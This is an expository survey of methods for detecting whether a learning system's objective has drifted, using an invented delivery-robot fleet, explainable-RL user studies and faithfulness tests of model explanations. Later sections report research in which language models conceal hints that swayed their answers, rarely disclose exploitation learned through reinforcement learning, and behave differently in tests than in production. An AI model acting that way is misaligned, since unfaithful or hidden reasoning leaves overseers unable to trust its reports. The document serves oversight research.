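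Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, restrict the change differently, by looking for the explanation with the fewest switches between reward functions. This suits abrupt changes better than gradual ones, such as a weight that slides from 1 to 0.7 over a month. Their method also assumes that the effects of actions are known and fixed, so it may infer a switch in reward from behaviour caused by the roadworks unless somebody adds them to the model.

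*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) infers a small set of goals that an agent alternates between. Its method recovered three goals (seeking water, going home and exploring) from the movements of ten thirsty mice in a labyrinth. A robot that alternates between delivering and recharging has not drifted, but a method that allows only one goal could mistake a change in how often the robot recharges for a change in its objective.

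A robot's objective is also harder to infer while the robot is still learning, because it does not yet choose well by that objective. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) infers the reward from the agent's behaviour as it learns, assuming that the agent improves its policy by a standard procedure. The paper tests this method only on simple motion-planning problems.

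A company that has stored its approved policy can compare the new one with it directly. *IR³* (2026) describes a method that does this by assuming that the new policy is the old one reweighted by a reward:

new chance of a response ∝ old chance × exp(reward)

If the new policy gives one response twice as often as before and another half as often, the first response's reward is higher than the second's by log 4, or about 1.4. The formula determines only such differences between responses to the same input. It does not distinguish a change in motives from a change in knowledge. For the fleet, it would assign a higher reward to detours even if the robots took them only because they had learned about the roadworks.

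### Differences of preference and differences of ability

Two policies may also behave differently because one is better at the task. Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed a way to separate differences in ability from differences in preference.

Their method runs one policy and checks at each step whether the other would have acted differently. When the two disagree, it lets each continue from that point for up to 10 steps and records where each ends up. It then resets the environment and carries on with the first policy. A disagreement counts as one of preference only if it meets three conditions:

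- Both policies are confident. The method converts each policy's estimates of how good its actions are into shares that add up to 1, and the average of the two top shares must exceed 0.8.
- Both rate the situation where they disagree about equally, within 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.
- Each rates its own outcome about as highly as the other rates its own, again within 0.1.

If one policy assigns a much lower value to the outcome it reached than the other assigns to its own, the method treats the disagreement as a sign of weaker ability. Across the remaining disagreements, it reports which outcome features differ significantly between the policies.

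Gajcin and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that had to merge into a lane occupied by another car. They trained a cautious policy that gave no weight to progress along the road, then trained others with increasing weights and compared each with the cautious one:

| Weight on progress | Disagreements with the cautious policy | Classed as preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,490 | 0 |
| 2 | 2,779 | 182 |
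| 3 | 2,464 | 216 |
| 4 | 2,756 | 927 |

The method found no disagreements of preference between policies trained in the same way on the same reward, or between a competent policy and one trained for a tenth as long. Both kinds of pair disagreed roughly 2,000 to 3,000 times, so counting disagreements alone would have been badly misleading.

The first row of the table matters most for drift. A policy with a weight of 1 had a different objective from the cautious policy, but both merged behind the other car, so the method found no difference in preference. It could also miss a weight that had started to fall but had not yet changed what the robots do.

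The method also needs access that many supervisors lack, both to the two policies' estimates of each action's value and to an environment that can be reset to any point. People have to set the three thresholds by hand. All the policies in the test had trained in the same environment, whereas the fleet's stored policy was trained only on the old streets. It could score as confident and satisfied with a route because its estimates are out of date, and the method might then report a difference in knowledge as a difference in preference. The supervisor could reduce this risk by first letting a copy of the old policy relearn its travel times, with its weights held fixed.

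### A test on which the explanations disagree

A supervisor can check a system's objective without recovering all of it. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) propose a short set of test situations, something like a driving test, that shows whether a robot's values match its owner's. They proved that two specially built environments can be enough if the robot acts rationally and its reward is a weighted sum of features its owner knows.

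Two trips would be enough to test whether a robot's weight on lateness is within the invented fleet's approved range of 0.9 to 1.1. On the first, going slowly saves 4.5 units of energy but adds 5 minutes, and the robot should go fast. On the second, going slowly saves 5.5 units for the same delay, and the robot should go slowly. A robot with a weight of 0.7 would fail the first trip by going slowly. The test works only if the robots' choices depend on nothing but lateness and energy.

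Suppose they may not be. The robots have been leaving the main street, where the roadworks are, for a slower back street that is both flatter and quieter. Perhaps their weights are unchanged and the back street is now the better choice. Perhaps they now give more weight to energy, which is the same as a fall in w to 0.7. Or perhaps they have become more cautious and treat each pedestrian they pass as a cost of 0.1 units, which nobody approved. To separate these explanations, the supervisor needs streets where saving energy and avoiding people pull in opposite directions:

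| Route | Energy | Minutes late | Pedestrians passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main street with roadworks | 12 | 0 | 20 |
| Back street | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Short, steep, empty street | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Long, flat, crowded street | 8 | 5 | 40 |
| Short, flat, crowded street | 8 | 0 | 40 |
| Long, flat, empty street | 9 | 2 | 0 |

Each explanation predicts the cheaper route in each pair, with the costs in brackets:

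| Choice offered | Weights unchanged | More weight on energy | More cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main street or back street | Back (11 against 12) | Back (9.5 against 12) | Back (11 against 14) |
| Steep and empty, or flat and crowded | Steep (12 against 13) | Flat (11.5 against 12) | Steep (12 against 17) |
| Short and crowded, or long and empty | Short (8 against 11) | Short (8 against 10.4) | Long (11 against 12) |

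The everyday choice can't distinguish the three explanations, because all of them predict the back street. In the second row, robots that give more weight to energy take the flat, crowded street, while cautious robots and robots with unchanged weights take the steep, empty one. The supervisor needs the third row to tell the last two groups apart.

These tests still cannot rule out an explanation that nobody has listed. Robots that had become more cautious and also gave more weight to energy would behave exactly like robots that had only become more cautious in both tests. A further test with two empty streets, one steep and one flat, would reveal the change in the energy weight.

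### Unsafe, costly and uninformative tests

If the supervisor suspects that the one-metre distance constraint has weakened, they should test the robot in a simulator or a closed yard rather than on a crowded street. Route choice is easier to test safely, because the company can give the policy a made-up map and see which route it selects without moving a robot.

Live tests also delay parcels, and tests that cause little delay may not provide much evidence. If the robots choose with some randomness (a β of 1), those that weigh energy more would take the flat, crowded street on about 12 of 20 test runs, those with unchanged weights on about 5, and the cautious ones on almost none. The difference between 12 and 5 is useful, but chance variation could still make the first two groups hard to tell apart. They would be much easier to distinguish on a longer trip where the flat street saved 17 units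 but made the customer's parcel 20 minutes late. The robots that weigh energy more would then take that street about 95% of the time, and those with unchanged weights about 5%.

A robot may also choose the flat street because its ageing battery can no longer manage the hill, or because its policy has never encountered a steep street, in which case the choice is weak evidence of its objective. The supervisor can guard against the second possibility by giving the approved policy the same test. If that policy also picks the flat, crowded street, the choice is not evidence of recent drift, though it may reveal a goal that was wrong from the start.

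Brown and colleagues showed that a tester who can only ask a robot what it would do in particular situations can never verify the robot's values exactly, even if it answers every question correctly. For example, a robot that is indifferent between all routes might happen to choose the right one every time.

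## Explaining a change in behaviour so that people can recognise the objective

A system that explained its own choices could spare the supervisor some of this testing. Suppose a robot in the invented fleet reports why it took the back street. If the report includes how much energy the robot would use to save a minute, the supervisor can compare that figure with the approved weight. If the robot reports only the roadworks, the explanation may be true, but the supervisor still can't tell from it whether the weight has changed.

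### Traces and models of requirements

The simplest kind of explanation is a trace, a record that the system writes each time it adapts. A full trace has four entries: the event that triggered the change, the goal the system was pursuing, the option it chose and the effect it expected. If the actual effect differs from the expected one, the system may have had wrong information about its surroundings.

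*A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems* (Metzger, Laufer and colleagues, 2023) reviews several ways to store such records. In one, engineers keep a graph of the system's history and query it while the system runs or after an incident. In another, they keep successive versions of a provenance graph, which links each piece of data to whatever produced it. Engineers can compare the versions to see whether the system's model has changed, then follow the links to find out who changed it and why. This comes closer to answering the supervisor's question than an explanation of any single decision does. But the graphs soon grow too complex to read without a query language, and their developers did not consider reinforcement learning. In a fleet that learns daily, the graph would attribute every change to the same training program.

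Beyer and colleagues describe a proposal for agents that store their beliefs and goals explicitly. Such an agent explains an action by citing either a belief, such as that the main street is blocked, or a goal, such as saving energy. This distinction is useful to the supervisor because legitimate adaptation should change a robot's beliefs but not its goals. However, a neural network has no separate list of goals to report.

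The robot vacuum cleaner in Bencomo and colleagues' paper explained its behaviour using a model of its requirements. Such an explanation traces a behaviour up through links in the model to the requirement that the behaviour serves. Later research, which Metzger and colleagues also review, added information about how well the behaviour satisfies each of several competing goals. If a learned policy moved away from the goals that developers had written into such a model, an explanation drawn from the model would still name those goals.

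### Explaining a trade-off

People who ask why a system did something often want to know why it did not do something else. In *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020) built explanations that answer this second question for a robot that crosses a building. Its planner minimises a weighted sum of travel time, collisions and intrusion into private areas.

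After the planner finds the best route, the software plans again for each objective in turn, looking for a route that improves that objective by roughly a set amount. If a better route for that objective exists, the software fills in a template with what the alternative would gain, what it would lose, and a statement that the gain is not worth the loss. If no route improves the objective, the software reports that its value is already the best possible. The set amount must be chosen carefully, because an alternative almost identical to the chosen route reveals little about the trade-off.

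Each alternative the planner rejects limits what its weights could be. In one of the paper's examples, the robot rejects a route that is 5 minutes shorter because it would add 0.4 expected collisions. If the routes are otherwise equal, the robot must treat one collision as worse than a 5 ÷ 0.4 = 12.5 minute delay. An owner who considers a collision no worse than a 10-minute delay can see that the robot's priorities differ from their own.

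This planner's weights are written into its cost formula. For a learned policy, reward decomposition offers a substitute by splitting the reward into parts before training. Feit, Metzger and Pohl (2022), in *Explaining Online Reinforcement Learning Decisions of Self-Adaptive Systems*, applied it to a simulated web application that can add or remove servers and can show visitors more or less optional content, such as recommendations. In the version that Metzger and colleagues later tested with users, the main part of the reward was

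reward = 4 × (user satisfaction) + 2 × (revenue) + 1 × (running costs)

where running costs count as a negative number. For each of the three parts, a separate learner estimates how much future reward each action would bring. The system adds up the estimates and usually takes the action with the highest total. A chart then shows how much each part contributed to each action.

In one episode, traffic rose and the system cut optional content instead of adding a server, which sacrificed revenue. Later, it chose to change nothing. The chart showed that satisfaction alone was not enough to make this option better than adding a server, and the small contribution of running costs decided the choice. An engineer who disagreed with that choice could change the weights.

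Nobody could study such a chart for every decision, so the researchers' software, XRL-DINE, highlights decisions in which one part of the reward strongly favoured a different action. For each one, it adds a sentence explaining which goal outweighed which. Engineers can set how strong the disagreement must be for a decision to be highlighted.

Developers have to build reward decomposition in from the start, since each part of the reward needs its own learner. It also explains one agent at a time, so it would not show the delays that delivery robots cause each other. The charts can be harder to interpret when actions take effect at different speeds. For example, a new server takes a while to start, whereas cutting optional content speeds up the site at once.

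### Counterfactuals, highlighted inputs and plain language

A counterfactual explanation describes a situation in which the same policy would have acted differently. *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) finds such situations by searching ahead from the current one. It gives priority to situations that are only a few actions away, that the policy is likely to reach and that reliably produce the other action. An earlier method, GANterfactual-RL, trains a neural network to convert situations in which the policy takes one action into similar ones in which it takes another.

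Gajcin and colleagues compared the two approaches in their bike-share simulation. The neural network needed about 16 hours of training and then produced each counterfactual situation in under a millisecond, but 18% of these situations were implausible because they broke rules such as a station's capacity. Three versions of the search produced only plausible situations but took between 35 and 191 seconds for each. Even the version that changed the fewest facts altered about 12 of the 38 on average, and a supervisor who sees that many differences cannot tell which of them mattered.

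Feature highlighting marks the inputs that most influenced a decision. One common method, LIME, makes small changes to the inputs, observes how the output changes and fits a simple model to the results. For images, the highlighting is often a heat map. Highlighting shows that an input mattered but not what objective the decision served. For example, a pedestrian might be highlighted whether the robot is avoiding them or about to squeeze past them.

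Software can also give reasons in plain language. Sukkerd and colleagues' sentences take their numbers directly from the planner. A language model can instead compose the reason itself. Beyer and colleagues describe a study in which researchers asked a model to decide whether web addresses were fraudulent and to justify each answer within forty words. Reasons composed this way are easy to read but may not be faithful.

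### Three explanations of one detour

The invented robots may have moved to the back street with unchanged weights, with more weight on energy (w = 0.7), or with a new caution that adds a cost of 0.1 units for each pedestrian they pass. If the weights are unchanged, all three of these explanations are true:

| Form | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Trace | Trigger: roadworks raised the energy for the main street from 10 units to 12. Goal: lowest cost. Choice: back street. Expected effect: 5 minutes late, 6 units used. |
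| Trade-off | The main street would have been 5 minutes faster but would have used 6 more units of energy. The 5 minutes were not worth the 6 units. |
| Counterfactual | The robot would have taken the main street if that route had used less than 11 units. |

The trace shows that the robot had information about the roadworks, which rules out an outdated map. Drift is still possible, because a robot that had become more cautious or gave more weight to energy would produce an identical trace.

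The trade-off explanation shows that w is below 1.2, if only lateness and energy matter. This rules out the possibility that the robot now gives punctuality too much weight, which nobody suspected. The same template would reveal more if a robot also chose not to use a much smaller amount of energy to save the same 5 minutes.

The counterfactual is the most informative of the three, because the energy figure at which the robot would switch streets depends on its objective:

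| | Weights unchanged | More weight on energy | More cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the back street | 11 | 9.5 | 11 |
| Cost of passing 20 people on the main street | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Robot takes the main street if its energy is below | 11 | 9.5 | 9 |

A figure of 11 rules out both kinds of drift, apart from combinations of changes that cancel out. A figure of 9 shows that something has changed but not what, since a weight of 0.6 would produce it too. A second counterfactual could tell these two explanations apart. With the roadworks gone and the main street back at 10 units, the cautious robot would return there if it expected to pass fewer than 10 people. The robot with a weight of 0.6 would stay on the back street even if the main street were empty.

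Existing software looks for a counterfactual situation that is similar or easily reached, rather than one for which the supervisor's hypotheses lead to different predictions. All three explanations also concern the choice of route, so none of them would reveal that a robot no longer keeps one metre from pedestrians.

### Identifying a game agent's goal

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether people can recognise an objective from an explanation. They trained four agents to play the video game Ms. Pacman. One was rewarded for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and the ghosts they make vulnerable, one for staying alive, and one for losing a life as soon as possible. They then asked 100 people, recruited online, to identify which of the four goals an agent was pursuing. Each person answered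 16 questions, four for each kind of explanation. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| What participants saw | Correct answers | Main misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | Took eating dots for eating pills and ghosts |
| Forecast of the agent's rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | Confused the three goals with positive rewards |
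| Sentence naming the agent's next action | 28.7% | Chose "survive" too often |
| Image highlighting the most influential inputs | 22.5% | Favoured a wrong answer for every goal |

Only the video beat guessing for all four goals. It was also the least like an explanation, since it just showed the agent playing. Even with the video, participants mistook the dot-eating agent for the one that hunted ghosts about as often as they identified it correctly. The clips came from the agent's training, so if its objective had changed since then, a supervisor looking for drift would see only the old behaviour.

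The reward forecasts worked mainly for one goal. In 50.5% of cases, participants correctly identified the agent that was trying to lose a life, probably because it was the only one with negative rewards. For the other goals, they did little better than guessing.

The sentences naming the next action worked best for the agent that was trying to survive, at 46.5%, but participants chose survival 144 times when it was the correct answer only 100 times. The researchers suspect that people prefer to believe a game character wants to live. A supervisor might similarly assume that a robot is pursuing its approved objective and interpret an ambiguous explanation to fit that assumption.

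Highlighted images misled people in a consistent way. They most often mistook the goal of eating dots for eating pills and ghosts, eating pills and ghosts for surviving (and vice versa), and losing a life for eating dots. Towers and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the features people consider important for a goal and those that are important to the neural network.

Participants did not realise how poorly they were doing. They were confident or very confident in 220 of their 400 answers about the next-action sentences, but only about 28% of those answers were right. They rated their understanding of the sentences and the videos almost equally, at 3.50 and 3.56 on a five-point scale, although they were nearly twice as accurate with the videos. A company that asked its supervisors which explanations they understood, and chose on that basis, could easily choose poor ones.

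The study has weaknesses that may have lowered the scores. It had no attention checks after the introduction, several participants found the task or the explanations confusing, and the agents sometimes pursued their own goals badly. On the other hand, participants chose from a list of four possible goals, which a supervisor would not have.

### Judging a plan against stated priorities

Sukkerd and colleagues tested their trade-off explanations on a task closer to supervision. They recruited 106 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and kept the answers of the 99 who passed their checks. Each person received a price list that expressed a set of priorities in dollars, such as $1 for each second of travel. For each of three maps, they then judged whether the robot's proposed route was the best available at those prices. The robot had planned with the same priorities in half of the scenarios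 and with different ones in the rest.

Everyone saw the route and its expected travel time, collisions and intrusiveness. The 50 people in the explanation group, unlike the 49 in the control group, also saw one to three alternative routes, with the reason for rejecting each.

The paper's discussion describes people with explanations as 3.8 times more likely to be correct. But 3.8 is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.0 to 7.1. The coefficients of the statistical model imply roughly these chances of a correct answer for a typical participant and question:

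| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Robot has the person's priorities | 68% | 89% |
| Robot has different priorities | 44% | 75% |

Explanations made people about 1.3 times as likely to be right when the priorities matched and about 1.7 times as likely when they differed.

The bottom row, where the robot's priorities differed from the person's, resembles drift. Without explanations, people accepted an unsuitable plan slightly more often than they rejected it, and they were about as confident as when the plan was suitable. With explanations they did much better, but they still made more mistakes when the priorities differed. The researchers found no significant difference in how much explanations helped in the two situations, and in the model behind the table, explanations multiply the odds by the same factor in both.

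Some of the benefit may have come from the alternative routes rather than the reasons. A participant who worked out that an alternative was cheaper at the listed prices could reject the robot's plan without reading the robot's reasons for it. The study had no group that saw alternatives without reasons, so it cannot separate the two effects. If the alternatives account for most of the benefit, a company could have software score them using the approved weights and flag any that score better than the robot's choice.

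The participants also had exact prices to apply. A supervisor whose approved baseline gives no exact weights could read the same explanations and still not know whether a trade-off was acceptable.

### Reading the goals of a learning system

Metzger and colleagues gave the XRL-DINE dashboard to 54 people with a software background, most of them students or researchers. The participants answered eight multiple-choice questions about a run of 21 time steps in the simulated web application. They did not see the reward formula, so they had to work out from the dashboard which goal the system was mainly pursuing and which goals would have favoured other actions.

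Participants answered 76% of all questions and 77% of those about goals correctly, compared with an expected 21% for random answers. Each question took 77 seconds on average. Only 22 participants answered all the control questions about the introductory material correctly, and they scored 82%.

These scores are much higher than those in the Ms. Pacman study, but participants in that study had to infer the goal from less direct evidence. The dashboard names each goal and charts its contribution to the decision, so participants could read the answer from the display. That is a good reason to build named goals into a system. But such a dashboard can show only the goals its developers have named. If a robot started to avoid pedestrians, the chart would have no bar for that goal.

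The comparison with random answers may also overstate how much the dashboard helps. Metzger and colleagues left out a control group because they believed people without the dashboard could only guess, but an engineer with ordinary logs of traffic, servers and content could probably have ruled out some of the answers. In a later version under the same title, Metzger, Laufer and colleagues (2024) divided 73 software engineers into groups with and without the dashboard. The percentages above come from the first version, so they do not show how much the dashboard added.

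### Telling two agents apart

People can learn to predict an agent's behaviour without recognising its objective. Gajcin and Dusparic found this when they tested counterfactual explanations in a small grid world, where an agent has to get into position to shoot a dragon with trees and walls in the way. They trained one agent to keep penalties low by going around walls, and another to finish quickly by breaking through them despite the high penalty.

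Of the 121 participants who passed the attention checks, 63 saw counterfactual explanations from RACCER and 58 saw them from GANterfactual-RL. They studied each agent in ten situations with these explanations, then predicted its actions in ten new ones. Finally, they chose which agent they would use to keep costs down and which to finish quickly.

| | RACCER | GANterfactual-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted the agent's action correctly | 76.2% | 70.9% |
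| Chose the agent that fitted the preference | 53.2% | 58.6% |

RACCER's lead in prediction is statistically significant, but the difference in choosing an agent is not. With only two agents to choose from, guessing would be right half the time, and neither group did clearly better than that. Participants nevertheless rated RACCER's explanations as more useful, detailed and complete. The study had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether either kind of explanation helped.

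The agents differed most clearly when they met a wall, so someone could predict most of their actions correctly and still miss the difference in priorities. Participants also studied the agents one after the other and had to remember the first while judging the second. A supervisor who compares this month's robots with last month's from memory has the same difficulty.

### Noticing that an objective has changed

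In all these experiments, each agent had one fixed objective, and the researchers told participants what to judge. But a supervisor has to notice unprompted that an objective has changed, and distinguish this from a change in the streets. With explanations, people did well in Sukkerd and colleagues' task, which is the closest to checking a system against an approved baseline. They did hardly better than chance in Gajcin and Dusparic's, which is the closest to comparing an old policy with a new one. The tasks differ in too many ways for a firm conclusion, but the results fit the idea that a written standard helps more than a memory of how another agent behaved.

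Beyer and colleagues grade self-explaining systems on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 1, an explanation is available while the system runs. At level 2, the system also detects behaviour that needs explaining and explains it without being asked. At level 5, the system can explain all its past, present, future and hypothetical behaviour to anyone concerned. Of the 24 approaches that met their definition, five had reached level 2 and eight level 1. The other eleven were concepts or theories, and nobody had fully built a system above level 2.

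A system that explains only unusual behaviour could easily miss drift. In one level 2 approach, which researchers tried on a model car, a neural network detects anomalies and assigns each to a cause from a list it learned in training. A weight that slips a little each day may never produce an anomaly. Even if it did, the network could not identify the cause unless a changed objective was on its list.

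Continuous displays avoid this problem but can be ambiguous. In an illustration of the XRL-DINE dashboard, the reward for one goal falls below its previous low. Metzger and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the environment has changed and the system has not yet adapted to the change, but the reward could also fall because the system had started to neglect that goal.

Comparing explanations over time works only if the explanations stay the same when the system does. Beyer and colleagues found that research on self-explaining systems had not yet examined robustness, which includes whether explanations remain stable under small changes. If a system can explain two nearly identical trips differently, a supervisor may mistake a change in wording for drift.

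A company could still make trade-off explanations more useful by storing them. If arriving 5 minutes earlier was worth 4 units of energy according to last month's explanation, but not worth 3.5 according to this month's, no single weight on lateness fits both, assuming both are accurate and nothing else affected the choices. Software could search the stored explanations for such contradictions, so the supervisor would not have to remember earlier ones.

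## Checking whether an explanation is true

Comparing a robot's stored explanations from month to month helps only if they are true. An explanation is plausible if it convinces its reader, and faithful if it names what actually produced the behaviour. Readers cannot tell from the text alone whether a plausible explanation is faithful. In a city full of roadworks, "the robot took the back street because of the roadworks" would convince almost any reader, even if something else caused the choice.

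A system whose objective has drifted can produce that sentence without deception. Suppose the invented fleet's explanation software looks up what has recently changed on a robot's usual route and reports it. The roadworks are real, so the software finds them. But a robot whose weight on lateness has fallen to 0.7 would take the back street even without roadworks, so the roadworks in the explanation did not decide its choice.

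### Changing the factor that the explanation names

If an explanation names the right factor, changing that factor should change the behaviour. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes because a fallen tree blocks the road. If the tree is the real reason, the car should go straight on when the tree is removed. *Position* (2026), a paper on self-consistency in language models, formally defines the test as changing the factors described as decisive in the model's reasoning, then checking whether its behaviour follows the rule implied by that reasoning.

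The supervisor of the invented fleet could run this test on a map, without moving a robot:

1. Write down what the explanation predicts. Here, a robot should prefer the main street when there are no roadworks.
2. Switch off learning and run the policy on the original map, to confirm that it still prefers the back street.
3. Remove the roadworks and their effects on energy and travel time, and leave everything else alone.
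4. Run the policy again, many times if its choices are partly random.
5. As a control, restore the roadworks and change something irrelevant, such as a closure across town. The preference should stay the same.

A robot that always picks the cheaper route returns to the main street in step 4 if its weight is 1 and stays on the back street if its weight is 0.7. If the robots choose with some randomness (a β of 1, as in the earlier route tests), the results are less clear-cut:

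| Weight on lateness | Trips by the back street, with roadworks | Trips by the back street, roadworks removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.7 | 92% | 62% |

Both robots respond to the roadworks, so a supervisor who checked only whether the behaviour changed would accept both explanations. But the roadworks explain the preference only in the robot with the approved weight, so the prediction in step 1 has to be specific.

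Step 3 is hard to do correctly. If the supervisor deletes the roadworks from the map but the policy still uses an energy estimate of 12 units for the main street, even a robot with the approved weight will avoid that street, and a true explanation will fail the test.

A true explanation can also fail the test if a second cause keeps the behavior going after the first is removed. Suppose a street market adds 2 units to the main street, as the roadworks do. Without the roadworks, the main street still totals 12, so a robot with the approved weight still takes the back street at 11. The supervisor should then remove both causes, and afterwards restore only the roadworks. If the robot returns to the main street when both are gone and leaves it when the roadworks are restored, the roadworks are enough to cause the detour.

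A robot that has drifted can still pass the test. On this trip, any weight between 0.8 and 1.2 makes the robot switch streets when the roadworks are removed, but the company approved only weights from 0.9 to 1.1. A robot with a weight of 0.85 would therefore be outside the approved range, yet its explanation that the roadworks determined its route would be true. Setting the main street's energy to 10.5 would reveal the drift, because this robot would take the back street at a cost of 10.25, while a robot with a weight of 1 would take the main street.

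### Driving models that state their reasons

Some experimental driving models write a reason for each manoeuvre before they output a path. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, ran a version of the roadworks test on three of them. They erased the object named in the model's reason, such as a stopped truck, from the camera images and ran the model again. They discarded scenes where traces of the object remained, such as the red glare of an erased vehicle's tail lights.

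The new explanations never described the erased object as present, but the path did not always match them. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's original explanation was that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck erased, the explanation changed to nudging left because of another vehicle, but the path stayed about the same.

The mismatch also occurred in unedited scenes. When Alpamayo-1.5 generated text describing a move to the left or right, its path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes, about the rate of a coin flip. For another model, AutoVLA, the path matched in 187 of 202. This measure uses only the path's endpoint, so a car that nudged left around an obstacle and then returned to its line could count as a mismatch.

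Manalu and colleagues also rewrote the models' reasons without changing the images. For AutoVLA and a fourth model, ORION, changing the stated decision moved the path only about 3% as much as blanking the cameras did. Deleting the reason or replacing it with meaningless filler moved the path about 16% as much. AutoVLA's reasons therefore had little effect on its path, even though they usually matched it.

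*CausalDriveBench* (2026) describes a similar separation between reasons and driving. When researchers gave models reasons for emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration in the same scene, the models' paths were nearly identical as long as they had camera images or a record of the car's recent motion. The two studies disagree about Alpamayo-1.5. *CausalDriveBench* found that the supplied reasons had no measurable influence on the model, but in the experiments by Manalu and colleagues, rewriting its decisions moved its path 14% to 19% as much as blanking the cameras did.

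A model's written reason can be faithful without influencing the path it chooses, as long as the reason gives the actual cause. A model might see a truck, brake because of it, and separately write that it braked for the truck. But nothing guarantees that the text and the behaviour will still match when the model learns something new. Foutter and colleagues compared two versions of an Alpamayo model, one with extra reinforcement learning, on 200 scenes. The extra training often improved the path even where the written reasoning had stayed the same or become worse.

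They then trained a planner to keep its observations, reasons and actions consistent with each other. It responded 1.6 times as strongly as a leading existing model to rare, artificially altered scenes. They point out that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model can write a perfectly consistent account while computing its action in another way.

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found a related weakness in language models by comparing cases in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. The step-by-step reasoning was still 96% as similar as when the answer stayed the same, and only the final attribution changed. Only GPT-4o's reasoning clearly changed with its answer. A supervisor who looks for drift by comparing the wording of old and new explanations could therefore find almost no difference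 even when the answer has reversed.

### How often language models disclose an influence

In another common test of faithfulness, researchers add an influence and see whether the model mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces the approach to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who planted biases in prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority. The biases swayed the models' answers, but the models did not mention them in their reasoning.

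Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) applied the idea to models that reason at length before answering. As Young recounts, the researchers added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When reinforcement learning made a model exploit hints more often, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time. This last result is the closest to drift, because learning changed what the model did but its stated reasons rarely reflected the change.

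Young repeated the hint test on 12 models whose parameters are public. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer for that question. One hint said a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another said the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. The text hints made models switch to the wrong answer in 10,276 cases, and an AI judge found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was not strongly related to model size.

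These percentages depend heavily on the scoring method. The main judge checked whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method, which accepted any reasoning that contained certain phrases about the hint, gave 82.6%. For the professor hints, the second method gave 97.3% and the main judge gave 53.9%, probably because many models mentioned the professor without presenting the professor's opinion as a reason for their answer. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, far above the 39% Anthropic reported, and Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and updates to the model may all have contributed.

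The models acknowledged their own supposed earlier answer least often, in 35.5% of cases. That is a bad sign for detecting drift, because Arike and colleagues suspected that their trading agents drifted by copying their own past actions. An agent influenced in this way may well give another reason for its actions.

Which text the supervisor reads also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases where a hint changed a model's answer. Models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning but not in their final message in 55.4% of these cases, and in neither place in 11.8%. A company that stores only the final message would lose more than half of the disclosures its system wrote.

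### Records and comparisons of versions

Some evidence does not depend on what the system reports about itself. The most independent is a record, kept outside the system, of every version of the policy, its maps, its settings and its reward formula, with the date and author of each change. For the invented fleet, this record would show whether an engineer had changed the reward for punctuality in the week deliveries began to fall, but not what the policy had learned by itself.

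The company can find out more by running the old and new versions on the same inputs. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes fixed tests that OpenAI tracks across generations of its models to spot regressions, for example in whether an agent bypasses an explicit refusal. The invented fleet's baseline includes the approved policy's choices on 200 test trips. If the current policy were run on those trips with the roads and energy costs as they were at approval, and it chose differently on many of them, this month's roadworks would be a poor explanation for the change.

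A system may behave differently in tests than in production. OpenAI found that some models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, although models with better test scores also tended to do better in production. Fixed tests may therefore be more reliable for comparing two versions than for predicting how often either will misbehave.

Researchers can also compare the internals of two versions of a system. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared language models neuron by neuron before and after further training. A neuron is a small unit of the network that responds to particular kinds of input. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that the further training had instilled. Researchers had planted these behaviours on purpose, so the result is weaker evidence about changes that build up by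 accident. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, which a customer of a closed model doesn't have.

### Translating internal activity into text

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that a language model converts words into long lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces words again. Natural language autoencoders turn those numbers into readable text. These tools matter more as written reasoning becomes less informative. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

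Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built each tool from two copies of the model under study. One copy learns to describe a set of activations in words, and the other, which is shortened, learns to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding:

score = 1 − (error in rebuilding ÷ error from always guessing the average)

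The finished tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8. The score does not directly reward a true description, but the descriptions became more informative during training.

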